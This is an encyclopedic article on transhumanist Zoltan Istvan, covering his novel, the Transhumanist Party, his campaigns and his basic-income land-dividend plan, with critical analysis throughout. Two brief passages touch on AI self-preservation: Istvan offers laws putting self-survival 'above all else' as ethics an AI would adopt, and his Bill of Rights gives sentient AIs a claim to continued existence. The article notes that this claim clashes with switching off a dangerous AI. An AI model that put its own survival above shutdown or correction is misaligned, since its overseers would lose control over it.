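# Zoltan Istvan: journalist, transhumanist novelist and political candidate

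## From National Geographic reporter to novelist

Zoltan Istvan is an American writer and political candidate who has spent more than a decade promoting transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Transhumanists claim the Enlightenment as their heritage, and the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology cites scholars who largely agree and describe the movement as humanism on steroids. Istvan cares most about life extension, the use of research and medicine to lengthen human life far beyond its current span. He first drew attention with a self-published novel, *The Transhumanist Wager* (2013). He founded the Transhumanist Party in 2014 and has since run for president and for governor of California without winning office.

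Zoltan Istvan Gyurko was born in Los Angeles in 1973 to Hungarian immigrants and studied philosophy and religion at Columbia University. Around 1996, while at Columbia, he came across a story about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He told Liron Shapira in a 2026 interview, *The Only Politician Thinking Clearly About Superintelligence*, that he believed in neither a god nor an afterlife, so living indefinitely seemed to be up to him. He decided to devote his life to the subject. But he took no part in the mailing lists where transhumanists argued in those years, and he calls himself a bystander until he wrote the novel.

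According to his author biography, Istvan set off alone at 21 to sail around the world with 500 books aboard, which would have been in 1994 or 1995. Shapira dates the voyage to 2002, but that looks like a mistake because Istvan also says he was on a volcano in Vanuatu in 1995.

He then worked as a reporter for the National Geographic Channel, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's profile of him. In November 2002 he published "Surfing the Volcano", about riding a board down a volcano. He claims to have invented the sport. On his web page *Volcano Boarding*, he writes that he first tried it in Vanuatu on a piece of wood and "officially pioneered" it on television seven years later. His coverage of the war in Kashmir became a documentary, *Pawns of Paradise*, and the Australian newspaper *The Age* bought rights to show it.

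The story Istvan tells most often is about nearly stepping on a landmine in Vietnam's old demilitarised zone, where he was filming farmers who dig up unexploded bombs for scrap metal. In one version his guide shoves him aside. In another his interpreter tackles him, and he lies there looking at the mine from inches away. In his Quartz essay *What it means to be a cyborg in 2019*, Istvan dates the incident to 2003 and adds that he lay awake that night and decided his goal was never to die.

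The Quartz essay says his transhumanism began with the landmine, but the class at Columbia came seven years earlier. Most likely, the interest came first and the accident turned it into a vocation. Pacific Standard's *How a Transhumanist Plans on Making a Splash in the 2016 Election* describes him as a budding transhumanist at the time, and he told the magazine he concluded he "shouldn't be doing dangerous things". The landmine story rests on his own account. Many profiles open with it, as does the publisher's page for a biography, Collective Ink's *Transhuman Citizen*.

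### The novel

Zoltan Istvan's *The Transhumanist Wager*, a page on his website, gives a chronology of the novel. He wrote down the first ideas for its philosophy in a journal in Costa Rica in October 2006, and by April 2008 he was writing about its hero. The book went through 23 drafts and took almost 7,000 hours to write, according to his note on Goodreads' *The Transhumanist Wager* page. It officially came out on 30 March 2013, his fortieth birthday. Indies Unlimited's *Book Brief* (2013) lists it at 150,000 words and includes publicity from the author's side claiming that more than 500 publishers and agents had "scorned" it.

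In an interview with Adam Ford, reported in 33rd Square's *The Transhumanist Wager* (2013), Istvan said he wanted his novel to have an effect like that of *Atlas Shrugged*, Ayn Rand's 1957 novel in which inventors and industrialists withdraw from a society that lives off them.

 

The hero, Jethro Knights, is a philosophy student who sails round the world alone, reports from a war zone and has his own encounter with a landmine. In Kashmir he falls in love with Zoe Bach, a surgeon who shares his hopes for technology but believes in an afterlife. Meanwhile, America is in a slump and turning into a theocracy. A preacher, Reverend Belinas, has transhumanist scientists murdered, and the government outlaws their research. After a personal tragedy caused by Christian fundamentalists, Knights flees and builds Transhumania, a floating city for the world's best scientists. The city defeats the world's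 navies when they attack.

Then he goes on the offensive. His missiles destroy the Vatican, killing the Pope and hundreds of people at prayer, and level the Kaaba, the Wailing Wall, Notre-Dame and the Kremlin. He ends up as dictator of the planet, where education is compulsory and reproduction is restricted.

Reviewers who shared Istvan's aims mostly found the book both gripping and crude. Giulio Prisco, in *The Transhumanist Wager and the terrifying struggle for the future*, called it a page turner with little room for character. Nikola Danaylov (2013), in *The Transhumanist Wager Is A Choice We'll All Have To Make*, loved the first half and disliked much of the second, but still thought it a must-read. Gabriel Constans, in New York Journal of Books' *The Transhumanist Wager*, thought the love story and the action worked, but that the whole amounted to philosophical essays "dressed up as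 a novel". Chris Armstrong (2013), in *Book Review*, defended the book, arguing that readers of a novel of ideas need to know what Knights thinks but don't need to know about his childhood.

Ordinary readers are more divided. The 978 ratings on Goodreads average about 3.5 out of 5, with nearly a quarter at one or two stars. One irritated Goodreads reader calculated that signing bonuses of a million dollars each for Transhumania's 10,000 scientists would use up the ten billion dollars Knights receives from an oil magnate before anything was built.

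The sales figures Istvan gives are rankings and downloads, not copies sold. Istvan (2013) reported on his blog that the book had reached first place in Amazon's Philosophy list on 28 May. The New Atlantis, a journal unsympathetic to him, responded in early 2014 that his "bestseller" had briefly topped a couple of subcategories. His website gives more impressive figures from that October, when the book ranked fifth among all Amazon books and had nearly 20,000 downloads in 24 hours. Downloads may not be purchases, so even these figures say little about how many people paid for the book. The book won the visionary fiction prize at the 2014 International Book Awards.

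### The Three Laws

Knights lives by a philosophy that Istvan calls Teleological Egocentric Functionalism, or TEF. It holds that the most urgent goal for any human being is to secure immortality, even at the price of turning into something nonhuman, and that society's most urgent goal is to end death for the individual. Three Laws of Transhumanism go with it:

1. A transhumanist must safeguard his or her own existence "above all else".
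2. A transhumanist must pursue omnipotence as expediently as possible, unless this conflicts with the First Law.
3. A transhumanist must safeguard value in the universe, unless this conflicts with either of the other two.

The format recalls Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, except that Asimov's robots put their own survival last. Because the ranking is strict, nothing of value under the Third Law, including other people's lives, can outweigh a threat to one's own life. The Second Law has a separate problem, since two people cannot both be omnipotent. Istvan seems to have noticed this, as Knights wants a universal dictatorship or "at least a draw" in one passage of the novel.

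In 2014 Istvan published the novel's laws in an article of his own, as an ethics for transhumanists that an artificial intelligence would also adopt. This makes them harder to treat as a character's creed. In a reply, *Relational Transhumanism*, the Christian transhumanist Micah Redding (2014) started from the opposite premise, that interdependence is the rule among people.

### The wager

Underneath TEF lies the Transhumanist Wager, Istvan's argument that anyone who values life should work on defeating death by science, since an afterlife cannot be counted on. Laid out in steps, it runs:

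1. A reasoning person who loves and values life wants to live as long as possible, and so wants to be immortal.
2. Nobody can know before dying whether anything comes after death.
3. Everyone dies eventually and may then cease to exist, and doing nothing does not improve the odds.
4. Scientific work can improve the odds, at a cost worth paying.
5. Therefore a reasoning person who values life should do something scientifically constructive towards immortality before dying.

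Istvan's short statement of the wager leaves out the fourth step, but the conclusion does not follow without it. He supplies part of that step elsewhere, when he asserts that researchers know success is only decades away.

He took the idea from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French philosopher. The futurist David Wood compares the two in *A muscular new kid on the block*, a 2013 post on his blog, dw2. Pascal argued that if God might exist and might reward believers with an infinitely happy life, people should bet on God by acquiring the habit of belief, because the possible gain far outweighs what they give up. Critics have long replied that many possible gods want different things, so the argument does not show which one to worship.

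Istvan's version avoids some of these problems. Its reward comes before death, where people can look for it, and laboratory evidence can raise or lower the odds. But it faces a version of the many-gods problem, because money spent on cryonics is not available for anti-ageing drugs, and the wager does not help anyone choose between them. Wood also points out that faith in science may be misplaced, which bears directly on the missing step. The argument doesn't require atheism either, since a believer who isn't certain of heaven could take both bets.

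The first premise is weaker than it looks, because a person can want to be alive tomorrow, and expect to want the same thing tomorrow, without wanting to live forever. Someone who loves life might think a few centuries would be enough. A Big Think post responding to Istvan also brings up an older tradition in which being a philosopher meant learning how to die. The post grants that not dying would still be better. The tradition also developed when nobody had that option. Istvan replies to those who hold that death gives life its meaning that few people would want their own children to die for the sake of that meaning. This is a good answer to the claim that death is desirable, but it isn't enough to make the case for immortality.

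He has since given up the strong form of the argument. "I'm not saying I don't want to ever die," he told Shapira; he objects to having death hang over him after seventy or eighty years. The argument still holds up quite well, since wanting a much longer life is reason enough to support research into one.

It is harder to settle how much this requires of anyone, but an example with invented numbers helps. Suppose a woman thinks that research at its present pace has a 2 per cent chance of giving her a treatment worth 1,000 extra years. By leaving the career she likes and spending ten years in an ageing laboratory, she could raise that chance by a thousandth of a percentage point. Her expected gain is 0.00001 × 1,000 years, or less than four days. Even if she minded the change so little that it was only as bad for her as losing one year, the loss would far outweigh the gain.

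Suppose a worldwide effort raised the chance from 2 to 12 per cent. Everyone's expected gain would be 0.10 × 1,000, or 100 years, and the bet would look excellent.

The wager is therefore much better advice for a civilisation than for an egoist, who does best by letting other people do the research. The woman's ten years start to make sense once she counts everybody else, because the same four days for each of eight billion people add up to around 80 million years of life. But that reason is altruistic, so it doesn't fit TEF, whose name includes the word "egocentric".

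Replacing the 1,000 years with eternity would save the egoist's version, but it would create other problems. Any chance of an infinite life, however small, outweighs any finite loss, so she should give up the ten years and everything else too. Prayer would also have infinite expected value if it had any chance of working, so the problem of many gods would return. Medicine cannot offer eternity anyway, because a person who never aged could still drown.

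Read literally, the conclusion requires only "something scientifically constructive", which could be a small donation. Knights demands much more, calling any choice that fails to safeguard, extend and improve one's life "a betrayal of that life". The five steps don't justify this stronger demand. Istvan's requests to real people have been closer to the donation. He told Prisco he hoped that a student might read the book and choose science over business, law or advertising. In ScienceBlog's *Zoltan Istvan*, an interview from his first presidential campaign, he proposed that everyone make a one-time contribution of 1 per cent of their net worth to life extension, which he called the Jethro Knights Life-Extension Tax.

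### Whether the argument licenses the violence

The wager is an argument for working on a problem, and Istvan needs further claims to justify killing for it. These come from TEF, which classes opposition that directly interferes with a transhumanist's survival as "criminal manslaughter" and calls on transhumanists to protect their goals by "any means necessary". Because the First Law takes priority, no danger to other people's lives would require a transhumanist to stop. Knights accepts this even for the person he loves most, telling Belinas, "I would kill my wife a thousand times over to reach my goals."

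The manslaughter claim has some merit, because if a ban delays a cure, people die who would have lived. But people who vote for a ban, or pray with those who do, are not attacking anybody, and self-defence does not justify bombing them. Gennady Stolyarov, who reviewed the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), sided with Knights for most of the war but objected to the offensive. He pointed out that Transhumania had the means to strike only those who had attacked it. He also thought the comparison with Rand failed here, because her heroes withdraw from the world rather than conquer it. Armstrong puts more weight on what the governments in the book do first, though he does not defend every tactic. Both men read the story as a warning about what persecution might provoke.

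Rick Searle disagreed. In *Stalinism as Transhumanism*, on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, he found a mixture of Rand and Bolshevism in the novel. "Betting Against The Transhumanist Wager", an essay on the same blog, calls the novel's philosophy fascistic. His sharpest criticism applies the First Law to the book itself. He argues that a book threatening nearly every community on earth turns the public against life extension, so Istvan has probably shortened his readers' lives by writing it. It is doubtful that one novel could do that much harm, but the criticism seems right about Knights, since a man who hopes to live for thousands of years has more to lose from a world war than anyone. Searle adds that the book scorns public health, although dull improvements in that field nearly doubled human lifespans and surely count as scientifically constructive.

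The bioethicist Wesley Smith, who is outside the movement, has called transhumanist obsessions "utterly solipsistic", and Mind Matters (2024) quotes the passage against Istvan. The phrase describes the First Law well, but it is less fair to transhumanists at large, because Prisco, Stolyarov and Redding all belong to the movement and objected to Knights or his laws.

### Istvan and his hero

Readers have wanted to know from the start how much of Istvan is in Knights. Danaylov raised this "reappearing question" again when he interviewed Istvan as a candidate in Singularity Weblog's *Transhumanist Zoltan Istvan on His Presidential Campaign*. Istvan has granted that Knights arguably goes too far in some ways, and has said he wrote the book largely to get the public talking about life extension. The *Atlas Shrugged* comparison he made when speaking to Ford, which 33rd Square reported, suggests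 a larger ambition, as does the novel's last page, where he hopes to change people's ideas of what a human being is.

Istvan has sometimes expressed views close to his hero's. In an April 2013 essay for Danaylov's site, he wrote that war zones had convinced him human life should be preserved indefinitely, "at any cost". He told ScienceBlog that he had cut one section of the novel, about nations where criminals would simply be left, because it was too controversial. In the same answer he proposed putting murderers who refuse treatment on an island. Asked in BioEdge's *A transhumanist in conversation* about war on behalf of the cause, he answered that supporters of many life-changing movements would fight for their beliefs if threatened. That reasoning would cover Transhumania's defence against the navies, but not the missiles that came afterwards.

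## The Transhumanist Party and the 2016 presidential campaign

Istvan founded the Transhumanist Party on 7 October 2014 and introduced it in a HuffPost column titled "Should a Transhumanist Run for US President?" He argued that one should, and proposed himself. According to the calendar on the party's first website, which Istvan still keeps online, the party's officers took up their posts on 3 December and nominated him later that month.

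The Daily Dot interviewed Istvan before his 2015 bus tour and reported three aims. He wanted scientists to have whatever they needed to defeat ageing and death, which he thought would take 15 to 20 years with proper resources. He also wanted Americans to embrace radical technology, and he wanted national and global safeguards against its abuse.

That timetable was optimistic even among his allies. *Future shock*, a 2014 TimesLIVE profile of Istvan, found others in the movement a little more cautious. Aubrey de Grey, the gerontologist who advised the party on ageing, gave only a 50 percent chance of bringing ageing under decisive medical control within about 25 years, a forecast Istvan quoted in a Daily Dot column. By November 2016, Istvan was also giving a figure of 25 years.

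Istvan said in Engadget's *What the Transhumanist candidate learned from the election* (2016), an interview from the last week of the campaign, that he had never planned to win. He had told Pacific Standard that he formed the party mainly to influence major politicians. In *Why I'm Running for President As the Transhumanist Candidate*, he called his candidacy "a wild request".

### What kind of party it was

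In practice the party was mostly Istvan, who was its chairman, treasurer and candidate. Its website described it as a nonprofit organisation managed by a company, the Transhumanist National Committee LLC. BioEdge's *Transhumanist launches campaign for US President* quotes an interview in which he conceded that the party had no formal paying members, and that he and his officers estimated its support from signs such as social media.

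An American party needs two separate kinds of recognition. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign money, decides whether an organisation counts as a national party committee. The states decide whose names go on the ballot.

Istvan tried once to register the Transhumanist Party with the Federal Election Commission, according to *Revolutionary Politics Are Necessary for Transhumanism to Succeed*, a column he published in Motherboard five days before the election. A director at the commission's Washington headquarters turned him down, explaining that he would need incorporated state parties, declared candidates for federal office and bank accounts with money in them. She gave him a manual of more than 100 pages, which he threw away. The party was taking in about $150 a month in donations and had never paid anyone a salary.

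Even with FEC approval, Istvan would still have had to qualify for the ballot in each state. A new party usually has to collect signatures, from a few hundred in the easiest states to well over 100,000 in California. GOOD reported during the tour that he was having trouble with this, and he told Engadget that changing it would take at least a few million dollars. The party was raising $150 a month. He asked Peter Thiel, an investor with an interest in life extension who was then backing Donald Trump, and got no reply. Other wealthy sympathisers said they would rather see him run in 2020. His name did not appear on any state's ballot.

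Hank Pellissier, the party's secretary until he fell out with Istvan, thought the arrangement was illegal. Vice's *The Transhumanist Movement Is Having an Identity Crisis* reports his argument that the party was legally a political action committee, which raises money for campaigns, and that FEC rules forbade Istvan to advertise it as a party. The FEC declined to comment. Istvan agreed that the party lacked FEC approval but denied that this mattered. He wrote in the Motherboard column that legitimacy comes from supporters and what they do, and sometimes from "the smoking barrels of their guns". This rhetoric resembles that of Jethro Knights, but the party had a budget of only $150 a month.

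Istvan could have taken the more conventional course of registering a state party, as Gennady Stolyarov, who had reviewed the novel for IEET, did in Nevada on 31 August 2015. This did not get Istvan onto Nevada's ballot either, but it gave the state's transhumanists an organisation, the Nevada Transhumanist Party, whose *Constitution and Bylaws* has rules on who may join.

### The Immortality Bus

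Istvan used a bus to attract attention to his campaign. According to GOOD, he raised $25,375 by crowdfunding to convert a 1978 Blue Bird Wanderlodge, a large motorhome. He and his helpers worked in his front yard to make it look like a 38-foot brown coffin, with plastic flowers on the roof. IEEE Spectrum's *AI for President* (2016) reports that the words "Science vs. The Coffin" ran above the bumper. The bus carried drones, virtual-reality gear, supposed brain-boosting supplements for riders to try, and a four-foot robot named after the hero of his novel.

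The bus was leaking oil when it left the San Francisco Bay Area on 5 September 2015. In the first week it stopped at GrindFest, a gathering of biohackers (people who experiment on their own bodies) in Tehachapi, California. There Istvan and Dylan Matthews, a reporter for Vox, each had a radio chip injected into a hand, which took 60 seconds.

The bus went from California through Las Vegas to Arizona, where Istvan visited the cryonics company Alcor, and then through Texas to Arkansas, where he protested against the ban on marijuana. In Alabama, his group handed out pamphlets inside a megachurch. He also stopped at a museum to the Freedom Riders, who had challenged segregation on buses in 1961, and argued there that cyborgs would need their own civil rights movement. In North Carolina, he debated John McAfee, the antivirus entrepreneur, who was also running for president. The trip ended in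 Washington in mid-December after 100 days, though Istvan gives its length as four months.

Istvan admitted in SBS's *The US Presidential candidate who wants to cancel death* that the bus was a publicity stunt. It attracted reporters from Vox, The Verge and Der Spiegel, who rode along. Tim Maughan profiled him for the BBC as the candidate "who drives a coffin", an article that Istvan claims more than a million people read. Mark O'Connell travelled with him for The New York Times Magazine, likened the bus to a sarcophagus, and also made it the subject of the closing chapter of his book *To Be a Machine*.

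Reporters liked the candidate too. *His name is Zoltan, he wants to live forever*, by a Fusion reporter who followed him, describes him as tall and broad with hair like a Ken doll, and suggests that anyone inventing a transhumanist candidate would have come up with him. In *Presidential Candidate Zoltan Istvan on Why Americans Aren't All Anti-Death*, Tayag found that he was not moderate in his words or actions.

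It is less clear whether the bus won over many people. Several of its stops, such as GrindFest, Alcor and a Florida congregation called the Church of Perpetual Life, were with people who already shared many of his views. The bus advertised immortality, and he told Engadget that strangers often asked whether he was some kind of Christian. Truck drivers seem to have influenced him most. After spending a lot of time with them, he became convinced that driverless vehicles would take their jobs within about five years, and decided that the party should support a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Five years later, in 2021, humans still drove nearly all American trucks.

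### The Transhumanist Bill of Rights

On 13 December 2015, Istvan sat on the steps of the Supreme Court and wrote out a one-page Transhumanist Bill of Rights. The next day he stuck it to a wall of the Capitol while police officers warned that they would arrest him, but it soon fell off.

The bill has six articles, which Istvan reproduces on the archived site. Four of them concern what a person, or something like a person, may do or expect:

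1. Article 1 entitles its holders to end their involuntary suffering, to improve themselves and to seek an indefinite lifespan through science.
2. Article 2 forbids cultural, ethnic or religious views, acting through government policy, to impede life-extension science, public health or the "possible maximum amount of life hours" of citizens.
3. Article 3 sets out morphological freedom, the right to do as one likes with one's own body or mind so long as nobody else gets hurt.
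4. Article 6 classes involuntary ageing as a disease and commits governments to fighting it.

Article 4 calls for every reasonable precaution against existential risks, including rogue artificial intelligence, plagues and asteroids. Article 5 calls on governments to fund space travel, partly in case the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

These rights belong to "human beings, sentient artificial intelligences, cyborgs, and other advanced sapient life forms", so a conscious machine would have the same claim as a person to go on existing. Istvan gave no test for sentience and no rule for cases where Articles 1 and 4 conflict. Switching off a sentient AI that turned dangerous would end a life that Article 1 protects, but leaving it on might violate Article 4. The party later addressed part of this problem in version 3.0 of the bill, from December 2018, which lists seven levels of sentience and reserves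 rights for beings at level five or above, those aware of their own awareness.

Article 6 is the most practical of the six. Regulators approve drugs for particular diseases, so a company with a pill against ageing itself has no disease to test it on. Article 2 is the least practical, because religious voters are entitled to influence policy like anyone else, and a law that removed their influence "under penalty of law" would hardly survive the First Amendment. Taken literally, the article would also stop a state from raising its speed limit because its citizens enjoy driving fast, since that would let a cultural preference reduce their life hours.

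The bill had no legal force. Istvan described posting it as partly an act of civil disobedience and said he was serious about rewriting parts of the Constitution.

### The platform

The first of the platform's 20 points was a transhumanist bill of rights, and the second was a culture of reason and secular values. The third was government protection against existential risks, including AI. Others called for a larger space programme, technology to eliminate all human disabilities, implants that would alert the emergency services when their wearer suffers severe trauma, and a "Transhumanist Olympics".

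Much of the rest of his platform would have been familiar to left-wing or libertarian voters. Istvan proposed legalising all drugs and monitoring offenders electronically to cut the prison population. He also supported fairer immigration, term limits and campaign finance reform. He wanted public education to be free at every level, and preschool and college to be compulsory. He called for ranked voting, some digital direct democracy, a parliament drawn from all professions instead of one full of lawyers, and women in half of the posts. He suggested to reporters that an AI might one day be president.

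The twentieth point would have replaced the military-industrial complex with a scientific and educational one. The money was to be spent on wars on cancer, heart disease and diabetes, "not on wars in far-off countries", as quoted in Scientific American's *Turned Off by Trump and Clinton*. This may be the platform's best idea. The Pentagon's budget was then a little under $600 billion, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, had about $32 billion. Moving a twentieth of the Pentagon's budget to the NIH would have nearly doubled the NIH's funding. The sociologist Steve Fuller objected that the party was too hostile to the Defense Department, which could be an ally in work on human enhancement and existential risk.

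The economics are harder to follow. The twelfth point is a basic income, on the grounds that robots and software would take most jobs within 30 years. Istvan thought it could replace welfare and Social Security without enlarging the government. The fifth point is a flat tax, with individual taxes eliminated as robots take over, but Istvan told Engadget that the rich would have to pay more and that federal land could cover much of the cost of a basic income. A flat tax can fall more heavily on the rich if it exempts low incomes, but the rich could not pay more in individual taxes once those taxes were eliminated.

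He also told the interviewer that his was the first political entity to support a basic income with any visibility. That seems exaggerated, since Switzerland had held a national referendum on one five months earlier.

The contradictions probably arose because Istvan changed his mind while running. By his own account, he started out as a kind of libertarian and moved left until he had adopted many of Bernie Sanders's ideas. He said that an artificial heart in France cost $200,000, and that he did not want to be "responsible for creating a dystopia" in which only the richest 1 per cent could stop worrying about heart disease. He lost many of his libertarian followers when he declared that everyone had a right to such technology and that government should provide it. He still spent about 20 hours at the New Mexico home of Gary Johnson, the Libertarian nominee, interviewing to be his running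 mate, but Johnson chose someone else.

### The result

In July 2016 Istvan campaigned outside the Republican convention in Cleveland and the Democratic one in Philadelphia. In *A Transhumanist Goes to the Conventions*, he describes encountering a white llama, a dancing mystic in purple face paint and Christians who screamed that he would burn in hell.

Istvan received 95 recorded write-in votes, from two states, out of more than 136 million cast for president, a tiny total even for a minor candidate. More people may have written in his name, because many states count write-ins only for candidates who have filed papers in advance.

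He did far better at attracting attention, which was the measure he cared about. On the archived site he claims that tens of millions of people heard of the party and that it probably ranked fifth among American parties for web traffic. These are his own estimates, but a survey of Google searches by the marketing firm iQuanti in the spring of 2016 gives them some support. It placed him fourth among candidates outside the two main parties, behind McAfee, Johnson and Jill Stein of the Greens. So he had made people curious about transhumanism. The searches don't show whether people liked what they found, which was what other transhumanists worried about most.

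### The dispute with other transhumanists

On 2 October 2015, while the bus was still on the road, Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, published a petition to disavow the candidacy. He acted on his own behalf. In *Transhumanists Should Disavow Zoltan Istvan Candidacy*, Cannon (2015) accused Istvan of misrepresenting transhumanism, stirring up hostility between cultures and running the party single-handed. He said he liked Istvan personally and would happily vote for an atheist who also represented religious transhumanists.

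Cannon complained that Istvan presented transhumanism to the press as if it included atheism and egoism. He compared this to the way the Westboro Baptist Church, a small group notorious for its anti-gay pickets, affects the reputation of Christianity. He had found it increasingly hard to interest religious people in transhumanism, and he thought Istvan's tactics could start wars, "as illustrated by his own fiction". He had asked Istvan long before to stop attacking religion. Two of the party's advisers resigned in the week before the petition, complaining that Istvan acted unilaterally.

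Ten days later Amon Twyman, who led the transhumanist party in the United Kingdom and had advised Istvan, published a statement distancing his party from the campaign. He objected to Istvan's conduct more than his opinions. Twyman wrote that Istvan was speaking on behalf of the party without consulting it, and that not every transhumanist puts immortality first.

Istvan called this a power grab. He told Vice that the party was like a startup, still too small for real democracy, and that he would give it "to the people when enough people have signed up for it". He doubted Twyman's claim to have 500 members and added that even 500 would not make a real party, though Istvan's own party had no formal membership.

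Istvan replied at greater length in the Motherboard column. He wrote that the petition's organisers had first wanted 1,000 signatures and lowered the target to 100 when few people signed, and he argued that this showed the great majority of transhumanists were not against him. The low number of signatures is weak evidence for that, because some transhumanists told Cannon they had stayed away so as not to give Istvan more publicity, and others had probably never heard of the petition. His 95 write-in votes are similarly weak evidence that almost nobody supported him.

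Istvan defended his attacks on religion by arguing that politicians who expect to be angels in heaven cannot care enough about medical progress. But the Congress he described as entirely religious funded the National Institutes of Health. His own position was softer than his campaign suggested. He told Engadget that his atheism "falls apart" on closer inspection, that he mainly opposed fundamentalism, and that he did a good deal of "aggressive activism" because he thought it necessary, though he did not find it philosophically valuable. This partly concedes Cannon's point, since the public had taken the activism for his philosophy.

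The publicity was a better defence for Istvan. Maria Konovalenko, a campaigner for longevity research, opposed the petition, and Cannon agreed with her that nobody had done more than Istvan to promote ideas explicitly in the name of transhumanism. Opinion was mixed even in Cannon's own circle. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Zoltan Istvan's transhumanism is convoluted. It's helping the cause* (2015) thanked him for the coverage, "wrong as you are". Nobody measured whether the campaign made Americans more or less favourable to life extension. It plausibly did both, winning over some young and secular people while confirming the suspicions of churchgoers, who are a much larger group in American politics.

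### The party under Stolyarov

Istvan stepped down as chairman and treasurer after the election, and Stolyarov became chairman in November 2016. Stolyarov had disliked the divisiveness on both sides and had told Cannon that the petition might do more harm than ignoring Istvan would. He had also argued in *Why Transhumanists Should Not Endorse the Two Party System* (Stolyarov, 2015) that transhumanists should not align themselves with the major parties.

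He gave the party the constitution and membership that critics had said it lacked. In 2017 the members voted six times on a new platform, replacing Istvan's 20 points with 82 planks. They also rewrote the Bill of Rights twice, expanding it to 43 articles. In his 2019 blog post *Immortality or Bust*, David Wood praised the new leadership team and its policy work, and noted that there was not yet a second version of the bus.

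The party reached 1,000 members in July 2018, of whom 704 could vote in the United States. Like Istvan, its presidential nominees in 2020 and 2024 did not get onto any state's ballot. It has since turned to endorsing independents and other parties' candidates. In April 2026 it had five endorsed candidates, its largest slate in any election cycle, according to Independent Political Report's *United States Transhumanist Party Endorses Candidates in Arizona, Wisconsin*. They included a Green running for secretary of state in Wisconsin and an independent running for a seat in Arizona's legislature.

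## The later campaigns: 2018, 2020 and 2026

On 12 February 2017, three months after the 2016 election, Istvan announced that he would run for governor of California as a Libertarian. His reasons were mostly practical. He explained in Engadget's *Transhumanist politician wants to run for governor of California* that he had learned an election is "a team sport", and the Libertarians had tens of thousands of active supporters in the state. He also considered himself a libertarian. He had looked at local offices around the Bay Area but found the competition fierce, and he thought he could win over Republicans and disgruntled Democrats in a race against Gavin Newsom, then the lieutenant governor.

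He wanted California to "bet the farm" on radical technologies, including gene therapies, driverless cars and 3D-printed organs. His most distinctive promise was a basic income with no new taxes.

California uses a top-two primary, in which all candidates share one ballot and the top two go on to the general election. The state Libertarian Party endorsed Istvan, as did Nick Gillespie, a former editor of the libertarian magazine Reason. On 5 June 2018 he came 15th of 27 candidates with 14,462 votes, or 0.2 per cent of nearly seven million, according to Ballotpedia. LPedia, a wiki about the Libertarian Party, lists 8,576 votes for him, but that figure comes from an unfinished count, since its total for Newsom is also about 870,000 too low.

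John Cox, the Republican who finished second, received 122 times as many votes as Istvan. Another Libertarian, Nickolas Wildstar, received 11,566 votes, and their combined vote would have placed 11th. Istvan still received about 150 times as many votes as in 2016, when no state printed his name on the ballot.

### The Federal Land Dividend

Istvan proposed to pay for the basic income by leasing out public land and sharing the rent. The first version covered only California. In Basic Income News' *California gubernatorial candidate proposes state-wide basic income* (2017), he estimated that developing 45 million acres of unused land would bring every household in the state more than $50,000 a year. Companies would lease the land and return it in its original condition or better, and national parks would be excluded. He expected the welfare system to disappear because nobody would need it.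 TriplePundit, a business news site, reported that he was thinking particularly of the coastline.

He called it the Federal Land Dividend because, as he wrote on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, the name "sits better with libertarians". He later extended it to the whole country. His summary of a Newsweek essay, *It's Time to Consider the Federal Land Dividend*, gives the calculation:

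1. The federal government owns 640 million acres, most of which Istvan regards as unused.
2. Estimates put the land and its resources at $100 trillion to $200 trillion, and he takes the middle figure, $150 trillion.
3. Divided among 333 million Americans, that comes to about $450,000 each.
4. Businesses would lease 60 per cent of the unused land at fair rates.
5. Their rent would pay every American, children included, $1,000 a month for decades or even centuries.

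The arithmetic works if the land is worth what he thinks. Paying 333 million people $1,000 a month costs $4 trillion a year. Sixty per cent of $150 trillion is $90 trillion, so the businesses would pay about 4.4 per cent of the land's value in annual rent, an ordinary return on property.

Istvan's $150 trillion valuation of federal land is the weak point. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a Bureau of Economic Analysis estimate of $1.8 trillion for all federal land in 2009, but considers it outdated and suggests several trillion. Donald Trump's interior secretary has said the land may be worth as much as $200 trillion, according to The Daily Signal's *Do the Feds Really Need to Own One-Third of All Land*, which gives Istvan some support. The higher figures presumably include oil, gas and minerals still in the ground. But a company that extracts them has to cover its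 own costs and pays the government only a royalty, traditionally an eighth of the value for onshore oil.

If the Bureau's figure replaces Istvan's and everything else stays the same, the monthly cheque falls from $1,000 to $12. With a figure of $5 trillion, it would be $33.

Actual rents also suggest the cheque would be small. The government already leases much of this land for grazing, drilling and mining. In 2024 it collected about $16 billion from energy and minerals on federal and tribal land and offshore, or less than $50 for each American. Istvan's plan would cost $4 trillion, roughly what the federal government raised from all taxes in 2021.

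In his 2026 interview with Shapira, Istvan said that leasing the land could give Californians a "huge basic income" of $1,500 or perhaps $1,800. He didn't say how often they would get it, but he probably meant every month, because Basic Income News reports that in a March 2018 talk in San Francisco he promised each American about $1,700 a month for life. His 2026 campaign limited the basic income to US citizens living legally in California, about 34 million people.

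Paying them $1,500 to $1,800 a month would cost between $610 billion and $730 billion a year, or at least $13,600 for each of his 45 million acres. Irrigated farmland in California rents for about $500 an acre, and much of the federal land is desert or mountain forest. If he meant $1,500 a year, the land would still have to earn more than $1,100 an acre, and the basic income would be only $125 a month. The 45 million acres are also nearly all the federal land in the state, including the national parks he promised to leave alone.

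The principle behind Istvan's plan is sounder than its numbers. Alaska has paid its residents a popular yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. But Alaska owns the land its oil comes from. A governor of California cannot lease out federal land, so Istvan would have needed Congress to agree.

Environmentalists would also have objected. Istvan had been a director at WildAid, a wildlife charity, but said that feeding and educating people mattered more to him than preserving land. He has since argued that nanotechnology and genetic engineering will regrow forests after companies cut them down. That would be a reasonable answer if the technology existed, but without it a company could hardly restore a mined hillside to its original condition.

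### The Republican nomination in 2020

On 19 November 2019 Istvan entered the Republican presidential primaries against Trump, with the slogan "Upgrading America". He said in Mediaite's *Meet the Microchipped Transhumanist 'Cyborg' Who's Running Against Trump* that he wanted to keep transhumanism away from "the new breed of socialists". He thought Silicon Valley had been drifting towards them for a decade, and argued that socialism in medicine nearly halts innovation. Three years earlier he had wanted government to provide life-extending technology to everyone.

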